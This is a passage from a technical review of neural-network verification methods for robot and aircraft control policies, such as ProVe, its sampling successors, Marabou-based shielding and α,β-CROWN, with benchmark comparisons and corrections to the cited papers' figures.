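Obeying the rules can even cause a collision. In a dead end with walls close on both sides, the TurtleBot's rules forbid both turns, and going straight means hitting the wall in front. For the broad aircraft rules, Corsi says a violation rate of zero is "not an objective", because a risky action may occasionally lead to a better outcome later. This fits rules that describe generally sensible behaviour, but it weakens the case for using the rate as a safety score, because some violations may be the right action.

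The violation rate also depends on the thresholds in the rule. Suppose a policy turns towards an obstacle only when the obstacle is less than 10 cm away. If the rule defines "close" as within 20 cm, the policy breaks it on half of the range, but if "close" means within a metre, the same policy breaks it on only a tenth. In the Kairos study, an obstacle counted as near when its scaled laser reading was below 0.25. Another threshold would have given different percentages, so violation rates are comparable only between policies checked against identical rules.

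Finally, each of these rules applies to a single decision. Corsi notes that they cover only the immediate consequences of an action, so whoever writes them must already know which actions lead to trouble later. Marzari and colleagues add that small errors can build up, so a policy may pass a local check at every step and still end up somewhere unsafe. Checking whole sequences of decisions requires a model of how the surroundings respond and takes much more computation.

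Part of this work could be automated. Marzari describes methods that collect safety properties during learning, to reduce the reliance on "brittle, hand-designed specifications".

### Looking up unsafe regions while the robot runs

ProVe returns the violating boxes as well as their total volume, which offers a way to use an imperfect policy. Corsi and colleagues suggest storing the boxes and having a simple controller check before each action whether the current input lies in one.

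The check has to keep up with the robot. One step of the arm takes about 0.01 seconds, and at the violation rates Corsi and colleagues found for it, searching the whole list took less than that. At a violation rate of about 12%, the search would take about 1.02 seconds, or roughly a hundred steps of the arm. A lower violation rate has a practical benefit here even if it says little about risk, because there is usually less to search. (A program that followed ProVe's sequence of splits, instead of reading through a list, would need far fewer comparisons.)

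To guarantee safety, the controller would also have to treat undecided boxes as unsafe. For rules as simple as these, though, it hardly needs the boxes. To enforce "never turn left when there is an obstacle close on the left", a program can compare the sensor reading with the action the policy has just chosen and block the action if they conflict. Storing boxes becomes worthwhile when checking an action takes a lot of computation.

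That is the situation in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024). The shield here checks actions against a logical specification that can cover sequences of steps, but running it before every action is slow. Corsi and colleagues therefore switch it on only where the policy might go wrong:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling-based successor to ProVe, divides the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions that may not be.
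2. Marabou, a complete verifier descended from Reluplex, checks the probably safe regions. Any region where it finds a counterexample joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average in one task. The merged regions may take in some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. A solver can rewrite the result as a shorter logical formula.
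5. While the robot runs, the program looks up each input and calls the shield only if the input lies in an unsafe region.

Corsi and colleagues tested this on Particle World, where an agent crosses a flat area with obstacles, and on robot navigation. They trained more than 250 policies for each task and kept the best five. They saw no collisions in 100 random trials of the Particle World policies, but verification found unsafe inputs for all five. In their test of ordinary shielding, the same policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% without a shield, which is low enough that 100 trials without a collision are unsurprising.

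Running the shield on every step removed the collisions but made decisions 31 to 40 times slower, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. With the stored regions, the shield ran on 29% to 45% of steps, and the slowdown fell to 13 to 22 times. Most calls to the shield were still unnecessary. The preparation took one and a half to two and a half hours per policy, nearly all of it spent on Marabou's proofs.

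In robot navigation, running the shield full-time slowed decisions by a factor of 4.4 to 4.8. With the stored regions, the shield ran on only 1.3% to 3.4% of steps for three of the five policies, and the slowdown fell to a factor of less than 2. For the other two, the shield still ran more than half the time. Corsi and colleagues remark that the size of the unsafe regions need not match how often the shield intervenes.

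The design keeps its formal guarantee only if Marabou has checked the regions where the shield stays off. Corsi and colleagues skipped that step for robot navigation to save time, so the largest savings come with ε-ProVe's probabilistic assurance rather than a proof. They also left the logical formula of step 4 out of the timed runs because evaluating it was slightly slower than searching the regions directly. The shield also needs a description of how the robot and its surroundings behave, which ProVe's single-step rules do not need.

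## How does ProVe compare with other verifiers, and what has followed it?

Marabou, the verifier that supplied the proofs for the shielding experiment, searches for an input that breaks a rule, while ProVe calculates limits on a policy's scores. Most verifiers take one of these two approaches, and the best current ones combine them.

### Searching for counterexamples and limiting outputs

A constraint-based verifier turns the network and the opposite of the rule into a set of equations and inequalities. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the rule holds. ReLUs make the search hard because the verifier may have to treat positive and negative inputs to each one as separate cases. Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, uses a version of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, and puts off splitting the problem into these cases for as long as it can.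 MIPVerify gives each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and passes the problem to an optimization program.

Reachability methods, the family that includes ProVe, differ mainly in how they reduce overestimation. ReluVal carries formulas through the network, and its successor Neurify also replaces uncertain ReLUs with straight lines. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies in [−5, 3], as in the earlier example from the thesis. Then

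αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 3(z + 5)/8

for any α between 0 and 1. Both limits are linear, so the program can go on expressing every node in terms of the original inputs, and terms that should cancel do cancel.

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 verification competition, adjusts α for each ReLU to make the final limits as tight as possible. If they still don't settle the rule, it splits the input box or fixes an uncertain ReLU to one of its two cases, much as a constraint-based verifier would. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observe that the best tools are converging on this combination, run on GPUs.

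α,β-CROWN also runs on GPUs and supports smooth activation functions, which weakens the case for ProVe's cruder intervals. But neither it nor the other tools in the competition report a violation rate.

### Decision rules in older tools

Earlier verifiers can check rules about which action a network chooses, once a user makes the network output the difference between two actions' scores, y₁ − y₀. Corsi and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that these verifiers don't suit networks that choose between actions.

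Their objection to the extra work is also weak. The last layer of such a network is normally a weighted sum, so a short script can subtract one output's weights from the other's, leaving one output instead of two and adding no layer. Reluplex was also already checking comparisons between scores in 2017, including Property 2 of the standard ACAS Xu set, which requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower.

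The subtraction helps some tools much more than others. In the earlier example, the score for left is 4x + 1 and the score for right is 4x. A tool that keeps track of formulas finds that the difference is always 1 and proves the rule without splitting. Interval arithmetic, which ProVe uses, subtracts [0, 4] from [1, 5] and gets [−3, 5]. That range contains both negative and positive values, so it doesn't prove the rule, and ProVe would gain nothing from the change.

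Methods that run the network on sample inputs do benefit, because they compute the exact difference for each sample. Marzari and colleagues use the encoding in ε-ProVe. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) also use it in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, and published their code as a toolkit named ProbVerNet.

### ProVe and Neurify on 15 aircraft rules

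Corsi and colleagues timed ProVe against Neurify on the 15 standard ACAS Xu properties. Each speed-up below is calculated from the two times in its row.

| Property | Neurify (seconds) | ProVe (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,037.37 | 345.12 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 19,352.12 | 339.72 | 57.0 |
| 3 | 1,359.89 | 159.22 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 113.62 | 132.31 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 22.07 | 5.16 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 4.91 | 11.50 | 0.4 |
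| 7 | 1,278.70 | 64.84 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 412.29 | 11.21 | 36.8 |
| 9 | 643.80 | 42.97 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 60.01 | 10.08 | 6.0 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 5.79 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 8.82 | 8.86 | 1.0 |
| 13 | 34.76 | 10.34 | 3.4 |
| 14 | 23.74 | 8.09 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 1,136.55 | 8.22 | 138.3 (printed as 16.6) |

The overall speed-up of about 22 is Neurify's total time divided by ProVe's, and property 2 accounts for 76% of Neurify's total. Without that property, the ratio falls to about 7.5. The median speed-up is 4.3. ProVe was slower on properties 4, 6, 11 and 12, though by only 0.04 seconds on property 12. Corsi and colleagues explain that ProVe must first load its data into GPU memory, which takes much of the time on easy properties.

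The entry for property 15 contains a mistake. The printed speed-up of 16.6 matches a Neurify time of 136.55 seconds, but the printed total matches the longer time. If the shorter time is correct, the ratio without property 2 is about 6.2 and the median doesn't change.

The comparison may also reflect hardware as much as algorithms. Corsi and colleagues describe one desktop computer, with an Nvidia 2070 GPU and an eight-core processor, and give no separate hardware for Neurify, whose method they consider hard to run in parallel. In their 2020 preprint, they reported that Neurify took 240 seconds on a property also numbered 2, about an eightieth of the time in the table. The two experiments must have differed, perhaps in which of the 45 ACAS Xu networks they covered.

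ACAS Xu is an easy benchmark for current verifiers. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check, and nnenum did so without a GPU. ProVe's average times on properties 1 to 4 were all above that limit. A verifier that only has to return a verdict can stop at the first counterexample, which is easier than measuring a violation rate. The verifiers could not stop early in 139 of the 186 checks, because the property held and they had to cover the whole domain.

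The competition, which ProVe did not enter, also tested whether the programs are as sound as the methods they implement. One set of 50 checks contained hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof probably came from a bug. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA, another entrant, reported 18.

### Sequences of decisions

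ProVe's rules cover single decisions. In 2020 Edoardo Bacci and David Parker published MOSAIC, a method that checks sequences of decisions using a model of the environment. The model can include chance events such as hardware faults. MOSAIC groups the possible states into regions and works out which actions the policy might take in each region and which regions could come next. For each starting region, a program for analyzing probabilistic systems then calculates bounds on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

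This probability can be no more accurate than the model of the surroundings, and the number of regions can grow quickly with the number of inputs and steps. The TurtleBot navigates without a map, so a full model would have to cover every arrangement of walls it might meet.

Some sequences of decisions are easier to check. The 780 navigation policies mentioned earlier come from a 2023 study by Guy Amir, Corsi and colleagues, who used Marabou to filter them. The study's rules against endless turning concern several decisions in a row. When a robot turns on the spot, the walls stay where they are, so most of its new laser readings are the old ones shifted sideways. A verifier can therefore link copies of the network, one for each step, and check whether the robot could turn left and then immediately back.

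Amir and colleagues also used verification to find policies that were too cautious. Tests on a real robot confirmed that policies the team had rejected were flawed. Verification also did better than gradient attacks, which look for failures by adjusting the input step by step.

### Counting the violations

In 2023, Marzari and colleagues introduced #DNN-Verification, the problem of counting the inputs that break the rule instead of only deciding whether any exist. They proved that it is #P-complete by building on an earlier proof about the problem Reluplex solves. The earlier proof translates a logical formula into a network. Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the solutions.

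Their exact method puts two questions about each box to a complete verifier:

1. Does any input in the box break the rule? If not, the whole box is safe.
2. Does any input in the box obey the rule? If not, the whole box is a violation.

If the answer to both is yes, the program halves the box and repeats the questions for each half. This is similar to ProVe's procedure, but it uses the verifier's exact answers instead of comparing score limits. Counting is slow. It took between 196 and 234 minutes for three small networks with two inputs, and did not finish within 24 hours with five inputs.

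CountingProVe replaces the exact count with a range. It begins by giving ProVe a fraction of a second to count the violations in the whole box. If ProVe doesn't finish, CountingProVe samples some violating inputs and cuts the box so that about half of them fall on each side. It then keeps one side at random and tries again. After s cuts, the estimate is

2^(s − β) × (violating volume in the last box / volume of the property domain),

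where β is a small safety margin.

This gives a valid lower limit even if the cuts are badly placed. Each violating input has a 1 in 2^s chance of remaining in the last box, so on average the estimate equals the true violation rate times 2^(−β). By Markov's inequality, a single run overestimates the true rate with probability below 2^(−β). CountingProVe takes the lowest estimate from t runs, which is too high only if every run's estimate is too high. The probability of that is below 2^(−βt). Doing the same for safe inputs gives an upper limit.

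Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, so each limit is correct with at least 99.2% confidence. Because the two limits' chances of error add up, their argument guarantees only 98.4% confidence for the range as a whole, not the 99% they state. For a network with an exact violation rate of 20.78%, CountingProVe returned a range from 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes.

### Sampling with a stated confidence

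The other line of work goes back to the sampled score limits of the 2020 preprint. On three ACAS Xu properties, with 20 inputs per box, this method was about five times faster than Neurify, and the two methods' safe rates differed by less than 1%. But the preprint gave no measure of how wrong the limits might be.

ε-ProVe adds that measure, using a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. If n random inputs from a box all obey the rule, then with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of the box obeys it. Twenty inputs are far too few. At 99.9% confidence, they only rule out that more than 29% of the box breaks the rule.

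Marzari and colleagues use 3,500 inputs per box in ε-ProVe. The method accepts a box as safe if the rule holds for all of them, marks it as unsafe if the rule fails for all of them, and otherwise splits it. With up to 10,000 boxes, the method guarantees with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of any accepted box is unsafe.

Marzari and colleagues also prove that the accepted boxes cover a certain share of the truly safe region. The proof requires the allowed error, 1 − R, to be less than ε^d, where d is the number of inputs and each input runs from 0 to 1. This second guarantee is useful only if ε is at most 1/3. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, ε^d is then at most 0.41%, but the experiments allow an error of 0.5%. At that setting, the guarantee doesn't apply to ACAS Xu or to any problem with more inputs.

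The coverage was good in practice. The counting paper and the ε-ProVe paper both report results for property 2 on the same ACAS Xu network:

| Method | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | no answer | stopped after 24 hours |
| CountingProVe | violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01% | 246 minutes |
| ε-ProVe | 2,462 boxes accepted as safe, covering 97.47% of the domain | 26.9 seconds |
| One million random inputs | violation rate of about 0.75% | 0.6 seconds |

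Differences between the computers can't explain gaps this large. The last row weakens the case for CountingProVe. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, a million random inputs give the violation rate to within 0.17 percentage points with 99% confidence. About 12,000 would be enough for a range three percentage points wide, which is typical of CountingProVe's results.

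Someone who only wants a violation rate can get it from plain random sampling, without ProVe or CountingProVe. But sampling can't prove that the rate is zero, and it doesn't divide the domain into safe and unsafe boxes.

ε-ProVe does produce boxes, but often thousands of them, which are hard for a person to interpret. RF-ProVe, the method that Marzari, Bicego and colleagues introduced, aims for fewer. It labels 20,000 random inputs according to whether they obey the rule and trains many small decision trees on them. Each tree divides the domain into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those that contain only rule-obeying inputs. It then tests a box with fresh samples unless the box already holds enough, and discards it if any sample fails.

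On DubinsRejoin, an aerospace control task, the aim was to cover 90% of the region where a given property holds:

| Method | Boxes | Coverage | Share of the boxes that is wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP (returns only proved boxes) | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

Without the fresh samples, RF-ProVe's error on this task rose to 3.43%. RF-ProVe isn't always faster than ε-ProVe. On Lunar Lander, a standard spacecraft-landing task, it took 59 seconds compared with ε-ProVe's 12, although it needed only 42 boxes compared with 440.

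For RF-ProVe, Marzari and colleagues set the same targets as for ε-ProVe, 99.9% confidence and at most 0.5% error. But its formula gives only 1,379 samples per box, which is enough for 99.9% confidence in a single box. To have 99.9% confidence in all the boxes together, it would need about 3,450 samples per box for 32,000 candidate boxes, the largest number they consider. The measured error still stayed below 0.5%.

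Sampling can also improve the straight-line limits that α,β-CROWN uses. These depend on the range of each ReLU's input, so overestimating that range makes them loose. If z really lies in [−2, 3], the upper line from the earlier example becomes 3(z + 2)/5. At z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, the upper limit falls from 1.875 to 1.2.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which estimates such ranges from samples and bounds the error of the estimates. Its results hold with very high probability, but not certainty. PT-LiRPA outperformed related probabilistic methods, especially at certifying that small input changes don't alter a network's output, and it shows promise on hard cases where formal verifiers fail.

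The 2026 figures for policies with a memory come from RNN-ProVe. Marzari and Marchesini train a classifier to recognize the reachable hidden states, then sample from those. The method guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that its estimate is within ε of the true value. Here ε is the margin of error, which combines the classifier's mistakes with the sampling error.

In their worked example, the target is a margin of 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. The classifier is wrong 1% of the time, which leaves 2 points each for checking the classifier and for measuring violations. Each step then needs

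ln(2/0.0005) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 10,368

samples. Marzari and Marchesini print 10,362, along with a slightly different formula that would give about 9,500.

RNN-ProVe estimated a violation rate of 13.37% on the 8 × 8 grid, with a margin of 1.05 points at 99% confidence, in about 0.02 seconds. A method based on linear bounds took over 17 minutes to compute a rate of 13.01%. On the 16 × 16 grid, that method timed out after 45 minutes, while RNN-ProVe estimated 0.79% with a margin of 2.61 points. The rate there is probably below 3.4%, but the result doesn't establish that there are any violations.

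The margins may also be too small. The theorem concerns violations as a share of all hidden states, but the reported rates are shares of the reachable ones, which made up about an eighth of the samples on these grids. Classifier errors that are a small share of all hidden states can be much larger as a share of the reachable ones. This matters most on the 16 × 16 grid, where the classifier was wrong 1.64% of the time.
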